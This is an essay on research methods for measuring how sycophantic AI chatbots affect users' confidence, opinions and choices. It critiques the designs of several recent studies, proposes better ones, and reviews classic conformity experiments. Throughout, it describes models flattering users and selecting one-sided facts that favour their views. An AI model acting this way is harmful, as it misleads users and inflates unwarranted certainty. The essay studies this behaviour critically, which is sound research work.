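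Participants decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger in one task, and how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each in another. Before each decision, they picked which way they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount". In the no-chat condition, they then went straight to their final choice. In the other two conditions, they first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes, starting from a ready-made message that described the task and their leaning.

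The two chatbots had the same basic instructions, but the more sycophantic one had an extra line telling it to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons. Its effect on confidence is therefore the effect of trying to build confidence, which is not quite the same as agreeing with participants.

To measure how far each chatbot took the participant's side, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations across the thirty tasks. For example, a decent hourly rate is a reason to take on more counting jobs, and boredom is a reason to take on fewer. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 read each conversation and marked which considerations the chatbot had raised. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 per cent for the more sycophantic chatbot.

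Part of this slant could have come from the participants, since someone who complains about boredom will get replies about boredom. So the researchers also coded each chatbot's first reply to the ready-made messages, before participants had said anything of their own. Most of the slant was already present in these first replies. The ordinary chatbot was 23 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration when it supported the stated leaning, compared with 29 points over whole conversations.

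The coding was imprecise. When four research assistants coded 160 of the conversations, they agreed with the model on 79 per cent of the considerations and with each other on 73 per cent. Two people who each ticked 31 per cent of the considerations at random, about the share the research assistants ticked, would agree on 57 per cent. Still, random errors would tend to make a slant look smaller rather than create one.

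Despite the slant, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings. Without a chat, people who leaned towards the higher option made choices about 1.03 standard deviations above those of people who leaned towards the lower one. The reduction of 0.22 reported earlier was about a fifth of this gap. Both sides moved by similar amounts. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result in a survey, 82 per cent had expected the gap to grow.

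A likely reason is that people had already thought of many of the arguments for their own side. The 38 per cent of considerations that opposed their side were more often new to them, so they had more influence. The more sycophantic chatbot offered fewer opposing considerations and left the gap almost unchanged.

After each final choice, participants rated how certain they were that the best decision was close to it, for instance within 10 cents of the amount they sent. A second question gives a rough estimate of how sure they still were of their first leaning. Someone who sent more than $1.50 also rated how certain she was that the right amount was above $1.50 rather than below. If she had first leaned towards sending little and was now 80 per cent sure of "above", she was 20 per cent sure of her original side.

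The table gives each chatbot's effect compared with no chat, in standard deviations. The last row shows how much further apart people with the two leanings became in their confidence about which side was right. A positive number means people became surer of their initial leaning.

| | Ordinary chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty about the final choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 | 0.54 |
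| Certainty about the final choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 | below 0.001 |
| Size of error, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.09 |
| Confidence in the first leaning | −0.05 | +0.12 | below 0.001 |

The ordinary chatbot made people more certain of their final choice but not of their first leaning. Their confidence in the first leaning fell by 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from no change. In a simpler analysis that does not adjust for differences between people and tasks, it fell by 0.07, a statistically significant drop.

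This counts against the idea that the ordinary chatbot mainly confirmed what people already thought, but it does not rule out that agreement raised some people's confidence. As in the example about New York and Rome, people who abandoned their leaning could hide a rise in confidence among those who kept it.

The more sycophantic chatbot made people surer of their first leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann add in a footnote that it raised certainty more than the ordinary chatbot did and reduced errors less, but their figures only partly support this. The extra certainty is clear only in tasks without a correct answer, where no one can check whether it was justified. In tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic chatbot seems to have raised certainty at least as much as the ordinary one while reducing errors by only a third as much. That would be worrying, but the difference in errors could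 easily be due to chance, and in the simpler analysis the two reductions were 0.12 and 0.10.

### What the no-chat group could not remove

Because the ordinary chatbot also favoured the user's side, comparing it with no chat can't separate the effect of information from the effect of agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann credit the rise in certainty to information, but one of their results gives reason to doubt this. Participants rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful than the ordinary one, yet it made them more certain in tasks without a correct answer. Certainty must therefore depend on something besides how informative people find a conversation.

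The no-chat group also spent less time on each decision. Conversations lasted three minutes on average, and participants sent between four and five messages, totaling about 84 words. If Heath and Gonzalez are right, three minutes of explaining could have raised certainty even if the chatbot's replies had been useless.

Conlon and Schwardmann rejected extra thinking time as an explanation for their results because what the chatbot said made a difference and the effect was no larger in tasks where people took longer. But these checks concern the shift in choices, and a person can spend three minutes building a case for a choice and become much surer of it without changing it. The second check also compared conversations only with other conversations, nearly all of similar length, so it provides little evidence about the difference between three minutes of thinking and none.

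Both kinds of conversation lasted three minutes, and participants wrote almost the same number of words in each, so time and writing can't explain the difference between the two chatbots. The extra certainty after the more sycophantic chat (0.19 against 0.12 in tasks without a correct answer) must have come from what that chatbot said. The first 0.12 of the increase could have come from the chatbot's replies, from participants explaining their reasons, or from both. A group that spent three minutes writing down its reasons would have helped to separate these two effects.

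Another limit is that participants rated their certainty only after the final choice, so no one can tell how much any individual's certainty changed. An average rise of 0.14 standard deviations could be a small gain for everyone, or a large gain among people who began unsure, partly offset by a loss among people who began too sure. The lack of an initial rating does not bias the comparison between conditions, because the researchers assigned the conditions at random.

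### When everyone uses an assistant

Naveed and Fain asked about confidence before and after the discussions, but gave every participant an assistant. The 200 participants had 597 discussions in all, about stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person talked to one of four versions of the same model. An "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, a baseline version had no special instructions, and the other two had instructions to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

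Confidence rose by an average of 0.382 points on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident". The average change did not differ significantly between the four versions (p = 0.298).

The study can't show that talking to an assistant makes people more confident, or that it doesn't matter whether the assistant agrees. The conversations account for all of the 0.35-point rise if people who discussed nothing would have stayed where they were, but for almost none of it if those people would have gone up by the same amount.

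Writing down reasons is an especially plausible explanation here because everyone had to do it. An automatic filter rejected messages that only said "I agree" or "I disagree", and the instructions asked people to explain their position before finishing. If writing down reasons caused the rise in confidence, confidence would have risen in all four groups, with only small differences between them. Naveed and Fain found this pattern, but it would also appear if all four versions gave people useful information.

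The lack of a significant difference also doesn't show that agreement had no effect. Each version had only about 50 people, and the baseline version was already fairly agreeable, so it differed less from the sycophantic versions than their names suggest. To claim that agreement has no effect, researchers would have to show that their data rule out any effect large enough to matter.

A second result suggests that the versions did differ. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent with the baseline version. After adjusting for the topic and for people's initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with it, Naveed and Fain estimate that the odds of a fall were 5.1 times as high with the objective version (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9 to 13.6).

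Two groups can have similar average changes in confidence even when the individual changes differ. Suppose that in one group of ten, eight people go up by one point and two go down by one, while in another group of ten, six go up by one and four stay the same. Both groups rise by 0.6 on average, but only the first includes people who became less sure. An assistant that challenges people might make some of them doubt their view and give others a stronger case for it, and an average would hide both effects.

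The evidence for the difference in falls is fairly weak. If the groups were about equal in size, 13.9 per cent is roughly 21 discussions and 3.6 per cent is about five. The test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they examined (p = 0.056).

Confidence fell in 9.7 per cent of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version and in 7.0 per cent of those with the mildly sycophantic one. If agreement protects people's confidence, falls should have been rarest with the strongly sycophantic version. Perhaps some people lose trust in an assistant that agrees with everything. Alternatively, the baseline figure may have been unusually low by chance, which would exaggerate the contrast with the objective version. Tone could matter too, since participants found the objective version less respectful.

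Even if the difference is real, it is unclear which version caused it without a comparison group of people who write down their reasons without an assistant. If this group loses confidence 4 per cent of the time, the objective version made losses of confidence more common, probably by raising objections that people had not considered. If the group loses confidence 14 per cent of the time, the objective version had no effect, and the baseline version prevented doubts.

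## Varying the assistant's agreement on its own

To measure how much an assistant's agreement adds to people's confidence, researchers need two assistants that differ only in how often they agree. A common shortcut is to compare an ordinary assistant with one told to be sycophantic, but that instruction changes several things at once.

Suppose Ana tells an AI assistant she thinks her brake pads have worn out. An ordinary assistant replies in 80 words that it is probably the pads but could be a wheel bearing, and explains how to tell. A sycophantic one replies in 150 words that she has a good ear for cars, that it is definitely the pads, and that three other signs fit. The sycophantic reply takes a firmer position, but it also offers different arguments and is warmer and longer. If it leaves Ana more confident, any of these differences could be the reason.

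A word limit can keep responses similar in length. Other differences are harder to remove, because a model told to please people tends to change its praise, position and arguments together. The high-sycophancy chatbots in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, for example, differed in more than agreement. Researchers who want to measure the effect of agreement alone have to control more deliberately what differs between the chatbots.

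### Assigning a position at random

One way is to decide by coin toss, before the conversation, whether the assistant will argue for the brake pads or the wheel bearing, whatever the user thinks. It will then agree with about half of the users who suspect each part. On average, the users it agrees with will be no more knowledgeable or confident than those it disagrees with. Any later difference between the two groups' confidence in their starting answers is therefore caused by the assistant's position and the arguments that came with it.

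Telling the assistant which answer to argue for has an advantage over telling it to agree or disagree. An instruction to argue for the pads makes it agree with users who first chose the pads and disagree with users who first chose the other answer. If the instruction also makes the replies longer or friendlier, it does so for both groups, so the difference mostly cancels out when researchers weight the two starting answers equally.

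The coin that decides which fault the assistant argues for has to be fair, unless the analysis compares only people who gave the same starting answer. If the assistant argued for the pads 80 per cent of the time because worn pads are the more common fault, it would agree with 80 per cent of the people who started with the pads and 20 per cent of those who started with the bearing. If the people who started with the pads were also more confident to begin with, agreement would appear to raise confidence even if it had no effect.

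On factual questions, one of the two positions is false, and models defend false positions less firmly. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), language models tried to persuade people of assigned positions, some true and some false, and conceded much more often when their position was false. When the researchers excluded conversations with concessions, the odds of persuading someone were still about 1.5 times as high for true positions as for false ones, but the difference was no longer quite significant (p = .053). They treat this reduced estimate as a lower bound.

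Leaving out such conversations would distort the results more in a study of agreement. Users who get an assistant to back down probably have the best arguments or the strongest views. Removing them from the disagreement group, while keeping people like them in the agreement group, would make agreement appear to raise confidence. Researchers should keep everyone in their randomly assigned group.

Assistants also shift towards the user's view on matters of opinion. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues assigned each of 266 people one of 50 controversial topics. Some read a fixed statement opposing their view, and the others debated for at least ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to oppose them. People's opinions barely changed, while the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs, and it moved further when the chatbot had personal information about them. A small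 change in people's opinions is hard to interpret when the chatbot's position moves too, because people may have resisted the disagreement or may not have met much of it.

Starting confidence also affects how easily people are persuaded. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, each extra 10 points of initial confidence cut the odds of being persuaded by about 18 per cent. In a study with a few hundred participants, one group can start out noticeably more confident than another by chance. To prevent this, researchers can sort people into bands by starting confidence and randomly assign them to groups within each band.

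### Changing the verdict but not the arguments

An assistant that argues for the pads gives Ana both a verdict and reasons. To separate their effects, researchers can write one balanced passage and vary only the last line. Ana might read that a noise heard only during braking points to the pads, and that a hum that rises with speed points to the bearing. One version ends "It sounds like the pads", another ends "It sounds like the bearing", and a third gives no verdict. Since everyone reads the same facts, any difference in confidence between the versions comes from the verdict. In a live chat, one model can write the factual part without seeing which answer the user prefers, and the software can add the verdict afterward.

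The passage has to leave both verdicts plausible. If the facts clearly favour the pads, "It sounds like the bearing" will look like a mistake, and Ana may discount the whole reply. The result will also understate the effect of agreement in ordinary use, where an assistant that agrees usually gives reasons.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, comes close to this design. The version that *Science* published in 2026 has three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two experiments, participants imagined they had written one of four posts on a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the AI model GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either an affirming reply or a critical one and rated from 1 to 7 how far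 they had been in the right. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Its instructions were to treat their actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the reverse.

| Experiment | Participants | How much higher people rated themselves after affirmation than after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | 2.04 |
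| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | 1.53 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 1.04 |

These differences are large for a seven-point scale, and the confidence intervals are far from zero. But they do not isolate the effect of the verdict, because the reasons changed along with it. Cheng and colleagues produced the critical replies by having GPT-4o rewrite the affirming ones using the arguments of a Reddit user who had judged against the poster. An exploratory analysis found that the affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which could itself explain why readers felt more in the right.

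It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from affirmation and how much from criticism. The reported percentages imply average ratings of about 5.2 after affirmation and 4.2 after criticism in the live chats. The whole gap could come from criticism, if people who had talked to nobody would have averaged 5.2, or from affirmation, if they would have averaged 4.2. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A group that received no reply would have avoided this problem, and asking for a rating before the conversation would have shown which group's ratings changed.

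The affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do. The live experiment therefore shows that people feel more in the right after talking to an assistant with ordinary levels of approval than after talking to an unusually harsh one. It can't show whether ordinary assistants make people feel more in the right than they did beforehand.

Cheng and colleagues call their outcome conviction, but they asked how right or wrong the person's behaviour had been. That rating measures a position, much as attitude extremity does, so a study of confidence would need to ask separately how sure people were of that position.

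People may also misread which side an assistant is on. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reports that in 19.3 per cent of cases, participants moved away from the AI's stance, for instance by dropping an answer it had supported. Some may have been contrary, but the researchers also found that participants misperceived the AI's stance. Asking participants which side they thought the assistant took is therefore worthwhile, but the main analysis should still use the side assigned to it, because people's impressions may depend on what they already believed.

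### Separating agreement from flattery

A factorial design varies two or more features independently. Testing agreement and flattery this way requires four assistants: one that does both, one that only agrees, one that only flatters, and one that does neither. Researchers can use every participant in both comparisons. With 800 people, they can compare the 400 whose assistant agreed with the 400 whose assistant did not, then regroup the same 800 to compare flattery with no flattery.

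The design can also test whether flattery changes the effect of agreement, but detecting such a change takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of agreement of the same size. This is because the estimate of the change has twice the standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of the estimate of the overall effect.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, used this design with 224 Americans, who each discussed self-driving cars with one of four versions of GPT-4o. All four opened with a neutral overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Two then sided with the participant, while the other two kept presenting pros and cons. One version in each pair also used praise and a warm tone.

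The study measured trust in the chatbot and not confidence, but it shows what a comparison of only two assistants can miss. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, with higher scores meaning more authentic:

| | No praise | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Presented both sides | 3.71 | 4.03 |
| Sided with the participant | 4.09 | 3.55 |

Agreement appears to have made the chatbot seem more authentic by 0.38 when it came without praise, and less authentic by 0.48 when it came with praise. Comparing only the plain, balanced chatbot with the one that agreed and flattered would have shown a drop in authenticity of 0.16, and a reader might have concluded that sycophancy hardly matters. Perhaps people accept agreement as sincere until compliments make them suspicious. The evidence for this pattern is not firm, because each average has a standard error of about 0.2 and the statistical test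 gave p = .033.

The two features also overlapped, because the instructions for praise included "You're absolutely right!" as a sample phrase, which expresses agreement. A better version would praise something other than the answer, such as how clearly Ana described the noise. Siding with the participant also changed the arguments, since the chatbot was told to emphasise only the benefits of self-driving cars to supporters and only the problems to sceptics. The versions without praise were more formal, which Sun and Wang accepted as typical of real assistants.

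Participants may also not have noticed much difference in praise. On a seven-point scale of how complimentary each version seemed, they rated the complimentary versions 4.97 and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant (p = .012), but with the standard errors they give, a gap of 0.16 would normally yield a p-value of about 0.3, so one of the figures may be a misprint. The gap in their pilot test was 0.70.

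Sun and Wang also found no significant overall change in attitudes towards self-driving cars. But the average could have stayed the same even if agreement made supporters half a point more favourable and sceptics half a point less. To detect such a change, researchers have to measure how far each person moved towards or away from the side they started on.

Cheng and colleagues test tone more cleanly. In the first of their experiments with imagined conflicts, half of the participants read replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in the style of a close friend without changing the content. The friendly style had no significant effect on how far people thought they were in the right, whether the reply affirmed or criticised them. However, a reply can be friendly, for example by opening with "Hey there", without flattering anyone.

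In the other experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers told half of the participants that a person had written the reply. Both groups got the same replies, all written by an AI. Participants trusted the supposed human more and rated the replies higher in quality, but Cheng and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the replies changed their judgement. If agreement worked mainly by satisfying a wish for approval, a person's approval should presumably have had more effect, although approval from an anonymous stranger may not have much effect either.

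### Separating agreement from reasons

An assistant's agreement may raise users' confidence just because it takes their side, or because it gives them more reasons for their view. Researchers can test this with four groups. The assistant agrees with two groups and disagrees with the other two, and it gives reasons to only one group in each pair.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, built up to this design over three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, simpler experiment, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, then gave both ratings again. The chatbot had instructions to validate one group's views and to challenge another's.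 A third group talked to GPT-4o with no special instructions, and a comparison group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with GPT-5 and 1,019 people, who discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare.

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports that attitudes became 2.68 percentage points more extreme with the validating chatbot than with the conversation about pets, and 2.28 points less extreme with the challenging chatbot. Certainty rose by 4.04 points with the validating chatbot and fell with the challenging one.

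The ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had predicted it would. It may have agreed with people less on a divisive political issue than assistants do on other questions, or mentioned enough opposing facts to offset its agreement. The result does not show whether people became more certain, since in Conlon and Schwardmann's study certainty rose even as people's choices moved closer together.

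Because the baseline was a conversation about pets, some of the 4.04 points may come from participants explaining their views on gun control rather than from the validating chatbot's replies. The comparison between the validating and challenging chatbots does not have this problem, because both groups wrote about gun control.

The third experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Rathje and colleagues dropped the ordinary chatbot and split the validating and challenging chatbots into versions that gave facts and versions that did not. The validating chatbot left people with more extreme attitudes than the challenging one only when the chatbots gave facts. The researchers conclude that one-sided facts drove the effects on both extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

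This is the most direct evidence so far that an assistant's agreement changes people mainly through the reasons it selects. The evidence is weaker if the conclusion rests on one comparison being significant and the other not. In an invented example, the validating and challenging chatbots differ by 4 points with facts and by 2 points without, each with a standard error of 1.5. Only the 4-point difference is significant, but the gap between the two effects is 2 points with a standard error of about 2.1, which could easily be due to chance. The conclusion needs a direct test of whether facts changed the effect of validation. The study could also have missed a modest effect of agreement without facts, since its five groups had roughly 240 people each, if they were equal in size.

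The effect of bare agreement may also depend on the topic. People don't usually think that a chatbot's opinion on abortion is evidence about who is right. But Ana may treat a bare "yes, it's the brake pads" as evidence, because she may reasonably believe that the assistant knows about cars. Bare agreement could therefore add little to people's confidence in their political opinions and a good deal to their confidence in factual answers.

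Even if the conclusion is correct, it doesn't rule out agreement bias as a cause, because choosing facts that support the user is part of that bias. A further comparison would give everyone the same balanced facts and vary only the validation, to show whether taking the user's side has an effect of its own. People may not correct for the selection of supportive facts, since participants in the three experiments saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

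### Checking that agreement really varied

An assistant may disagree with users despite being told to agree, or agree without being told to. Before recruiting anyone, researchers can check for this by sending each question to the assistant twice, changing only the view the user expresses. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* gives the example of asking whether films are getting longer, or asking whether they are getting shorter. Either question is likely to get an affirming reply.

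Repeating this many times measures the size of the effect. Suppose, with invented counts, that the assistant names the brake pads in 85 of 100 replies when the user suspects the pads, in 65 when the user gives no opinion, and in 40 when the user suspects the bearing. The user's stated view has shifted the rate by 45 percentage points. That shift may not all be bias, because Ana has heard the noise and the assistant has not, so her opinion is some evidence about the fault. To rule this out, researchers can put everything the user knows into every version of the message, so that the stated opinion carries no extra information.

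Such tests cover only opening messages, and Jiang and colleagues' results show how far an assistant can drift after that. Researchers therefore also need to code every reply in the actual conversations. Coders can record whether the reply sides with the user, which facts it gives for and against the user's answer, and whether it praises the user. Coding these separately shows whether assistants that were meant to differ only in agreement also differed in the facts or praise they gave. The coders should not know which instructions the assistant had.

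Explicit approval is much easier to code than implied approval. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort replies into explicit endorsement, explicit non-endorsement, implicit endorsement and neutral. Checked against human coders, it was highly reliable at telling the explicit kinds apart, but not at telling implicit endorsement from neutrality. They excluded the implicit and neutral replies from their main figures. In a live study, this could exclude many conversations. If an assistant explicitly endorses 30 users, explicitly opposes 20 and simply helps the other 50 with their plans, its endorsement rate by this method is 60 per cent, calculated from only half of the conversations.

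A check also has to measure whether the assistant sided with people. Two coders read 50 of Sun and Wang's conversations and gave closely matching judgments of whether the chatbot had understood the participant's opinion, but a chatbot can understand an opinion without siding with it. Participants' own ratings help here, though they averaged only 4.58 for the chatbots that sided with participants and 4.01 for the balanced ones. The check should cover every topic, because in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* the difference in uncritical agreement between the high- and low-sycophancy chatbots depended on whether people discussed personal or moral matters.

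The next step is to separate deserved agreement from agreement bias. *SycEval*, a study by Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues that Iyer summarises, makes a similar distinction, calling agreement "progressive" when the user is right and "regressive" when the user is wrong. It counts both as sycophancy, so its headline rate of 58 per cent includes cases where the chatbot ended up with the correct answer.

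When studying confidence, it helps to know how often the assistant would have agreed with the user without knowing the user's view. In the invented example below, an assistant that hasn't seen the user's opinion answers two-option questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and 70 per cent of users are right. For simplicity, the assistant is assumed to be equally accurate on the questions users get right and the ones they get wrong.

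| | Agreement if the assistant ignored the user's view | Actual agreement | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who are right | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Users who are wrong | 20% | 60% | 40 points |
| All users | 62% | 84.5% | 22.5 points |

The overall agreement rate is 84.5 per cent, but 62 points of it would have occurred anyway. The extra agreement with users who are right leaves them no worse off on the question itself, but it makes the assistant's "yes" weaker evidence for everyone.

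Opinion questions have no correct answer to put in the middle column, so researchers can use the reversed questions instead, or compare the assistant with people. Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with Reddit users. On average, the models sided with the writer of a post in 51 per cent of cases where other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The results of such a comparison depend on whose judgement the researchers choose as the standard.

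### Why measured agreement does not belong in a simple regression

Coding how often the assistant agreed with each person usually isn't enough to separate the effect of agreement from the effect of using an assistant. Researchers can run a regression that estimates how final confidence varies with assistant use and with agreement, each adjusted for the other, but the estimates will usually be wrong because the researchers did not assign the agreement. It arose during the conversation and depended on what the user believed and said.

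In a hypothetical study of 400 people, half are right and start at 80 per cent confidence, and half are wrong and start at 60 per cent. Researchers randomly give 200 of them an assistant, with equal numbers of right and wrong people in each group. The assistant agrees with 90 of its 100 users who are right and 20 of the 100 who are wrong. In this example, the conversation has no effect on anybody's confidence.

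| Group | Right | Wrong | Average final confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant agreed | 90 | 20 | 76.4 |
| Assistant disagreed | 10 | 80 | 62.2 |
| All assistant users | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| No assistant | 100 | 100 | 70 |

Comparing all the assistant users with the no-assistant group gives the correct estimate, zero. The regression instead estimates that using the assistant lowers confidence by 7.8 points and that agreement raises it by 14.1. The 7.8 points are the gap between the no-assistant group and the users the assistant disagreed with, who were mostly wrong and unsure from the start. The 14.1 points arise because the assistant mostly agreed with people who were right and already confident.

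Adjusting for starting confidence would solve the problem in this example, but only because nobody's confidence changed. Suppose the assistant's facts raise confidence in the starting answer by 8 points among people who are right and lower it by 4 among people who are wrong, and its verdict still has no effect. People it agreed with would gain 5.8 points on average, and people it disagreed with would lose 2.7. Agreement would seem to raise confidence by 8.5 points relative to disagreement, even if we measured each person's change from their starting confidence.

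Researchers could also adjust for whether each person was right, but only on questions that have a correct answer, which excludes matters of opinion. Even among people who are right, the assistant's agreement may depend on how well they argued or how sure they sounded. Researchers can't be certain that any list of adjustments covers everything that affects whether an assistant agrees with someone.

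Comparing people by the version they were assigned avoids the problem, but it understates the effect when assistants do not follow their instructions. Suppose the version told to agree sides with 90 per cent of its users, the version told to disagree still sides with 30 per cent, and confidence in the starting answer is 6 points higher among users of the first. The assignment changed whether the assistant agreed in 60 per cent of conversations, so its effect in those conversations would be 6 divided by 0.6, or 10 points. This calculation assumes that the version affected confidence only by changing whether the assistant agreed. If it also changed the facts or praise people received, the 10 points include those effects too.

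## Separating persuasion from conformity in experiments on people

Randomly assigning whether an assistant agrees with people can show that agreement made them more confident, but not whether they were responding to reasons, evidence or pressure. Social psychologists have studied the same problem since the 1950s, mostly by exposing people to others' opinions.

Researchers remove something that one kind of influence depends on, then check whether the effect disappears. Normative influence depends on somebody's approval, so it should weaken when nobody can see a person's answer. Informational influence depends on the belief that the source knows something, so it should end when people learn that the source was guessing. Persuasion depends on reasons, which people can keep using after they forget who gave them.

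Most of the experiments below measured whether people changed their answers, and few looked at confidence.

### Answering in public or in private

The best-known test is Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956). Groups of about eight male students sat in a classroom and said aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were following Asch's instructions to give the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The remaining student answered second to last. The task was easy, since 37 students who judged the lines alone made three errors between them. The 123 students who faced a group answered wrongly 36.8 per cent of the time in those 12 rounds.

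The group only called out numbers and never gave a reason, so arguments can't explain the errors. To find out how much speaking in public mattered, Asch ran a variation with 14 students who arrived "late". The experimenter told each student that he was too late to announce his answers but could sit with the group and write them down. Their error rate was 12.5 per cent.

The drop of 24 percentage points may understate normative influence, and the remaining 12 points may not be purely informational influence. All but one of these students assumed the experimenter would compare their written answers with the group's, so they may still have felt some pressure to agree. Asch acknowledged that the answers were not fully private. He also thought 14 people were too few to establish the drop statistically, although he had little doubt it was real.

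Students who wrote their answers also made a different kind of error from those who answered aloud. In rounds where the group chose the line furthest from the correct length, 81 per cent of the errors made aloud copied the group. None of the written errors did, and all of them were the middle line. Choosing the middle line makes sense for someone who half trusts the group, but it could also be a way to disagree with the group less.

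Giving people a reason to be accurate did not help separate the two influences. In another variation, the experimenter told 11 students that he would measure the lines afterwards and show everyone which answers were right. Their error rate was 36.7 per cent, almost exactly the same as without the warning. Asch suggested that knowing about a later check did not settle the students' doubts about who was right.

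Deutsch and Gerard used separate booths to make answers more private. Participants pressed a button to answer and saw lights, controlled by an accomplice, that supposedly showed what three other people had chosen. Another group answered aloud while sitting with three accomplices. Each group had 13 participants and 24 rounds in which the others were wrong. Participants made an average of 7.08 errors face to face and 5.92 in the booths.

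Privacy therefore reduced errors by about a sixth here, compared with about two-thirds in Asch's experiment. Deutsch and Gerard report the smaller reduction as highly significant, but with so few people, that would require participants in the same group to differ by only about one error, whereas Asch's participants ranged from no errors to twelve. The test also included groups that made hardly any errors and so could hardly vary, which may have made the reduction look more certain than it was.

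Some participants in the booths also didn't realise that the others couldn't identify their answers. Deutsch and Gerard thought complete anonymity would have made a bigger difference. They attributed the remaining errors to informational influence, because other people's judgements are often good evidence.

However, people can feel pressure even inside a booth. The researchers told another 15 participants in booths that they were competing with other groups, and that the five groups with the fewest errors would win theatre tickets. The average number of errors rose to 12.47, even though every error now reduced the group's chance of winning. Seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the other members, which nobody did in the ordinary booths. The tickets also gave the others a reason to look more carefully, so participants may have trusted their answers more. Deutsch and Gerard rejected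 this explanation, arguing that the others seemed equally willing and able to answer correctly in both conditions.

Asking the same person to answer in public and then in private creates another problem, because people tend to stand by an answer they have already given. Deutsch and Gerard asked some participants in the booths to write their own judgement on a toy writing pad before seeing the others' answers, then wipe it clean. Errors fell from 5.92 to 3.90, even though nobody else would see what they had written. When participants wrote on signed sheets that they would hand in, errors fell to 1.38.

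Someone who has gone along with a group in public may stick to the group's answer on a private form because she now thinks of it as her own. Researchers can avoid this by assigning some people to answer only in public and others only in private.

### Being observed by the source

A private answer may be hidden from everyone or only from the source, meaning the person whose message might influence it. Kelman's 1958 experiment varied whether the source would see the answer. Black first-year college students in the United States listened to a recording of a speaker who argued that some private Black colleges should remain all-Black even if the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation. Most of the students disagreed with this beforehand. Kelman described the speaker to some students as a man who controlled funds their college needed, to others as an admired student leader, and to others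 as an expert on the subject.

Every student then filled in three questionnaires. They signed the first, knowing the speaker would see it. They filled in the second anonymously straight afterwards. They completed the third a week or two later, in a different setting with little to remind them of the speaker.

Agreement with the powerful speaker fell as soon as the questionnaire was anonymous. Agreement with the student leader lasted through the second questionnaire but fell on the third, and agreement with the expert lasted through all three. These patterns match Kelman's compliance, identification and internalisation, respectively.

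All the students heard the same arguments, so the differences between the speakers' results show that who was speaking mattered. But the experiment can't separate persuasion from informational influence. A student who followed the expert's reasoning and one who assumed that an expert must be right would both have agreed on all three questionnaires. By the third questionnaire, the speaker was less on students' minds, but more time had also passed, so some students who stopped agreeing with the student leader may just have forgotten what he said.

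### Testing again after discrediting the source

People who have accepted a reason for a new belief should be able to keep that belief when they learn that its source was worthless. *Following the crowd* (Edelson, Sharot and colleagues, 2011) applied this test to memory. Participants watched a film in small groups and answered questions about it alone a few days later. In a later session, they answered again after seeing what the other viewers had supposedly said. For some questions that a participant had answered correctly, all the answers shown were false. Participants went along with these false answers about two-thirds of the time.

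A week later, the researchers told participants that the others' answers had been random and tested them alone again. People corrected most of the errors, but about four in ten remained.

Suppose Ana's assistant says "yes, it's the brake pads" and the confidence she reports rises from 60 to 75, but she then learns that a coin toss produced the "yes". If she had taken the answer as evidence, she should return to 60, because a coin toss carries no information about her car. If she had said 75 only to avoid disagreeing with the assistant, she should also return to 60, because there is no longer anyone to disagree with. A return to 60 shows that she had relied on the source, but not whether the influence was informational or normative.

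If the assistant had instead explained that a noise heard only during braking points to the pads, Ana could stay at 75 even after the assistant was discredited, because the explanation is true whoever gives it. Discrediting the assistant separates persuasion from conformity only when people can check the reason or recognise it as sound. If the assistant had told Ana that her model of car is known for weak brake pads, she would have had to take that on trust, so discrediting the assistant would discredit the reason too.

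To separate informational from normative influence, researchers have to tell people how reliable the source is before they answer, and independently vary whether the source will see the answer. The table gives invented percentages of people who choose the source's wrong answer. Without a source, 5 per cent choose that answer.

| | Source sees the answer | Source does not see the answer |
|---|---|---|
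| Source is usually right | 50 | 35 |
| Source answers at random | 20 | 5 |

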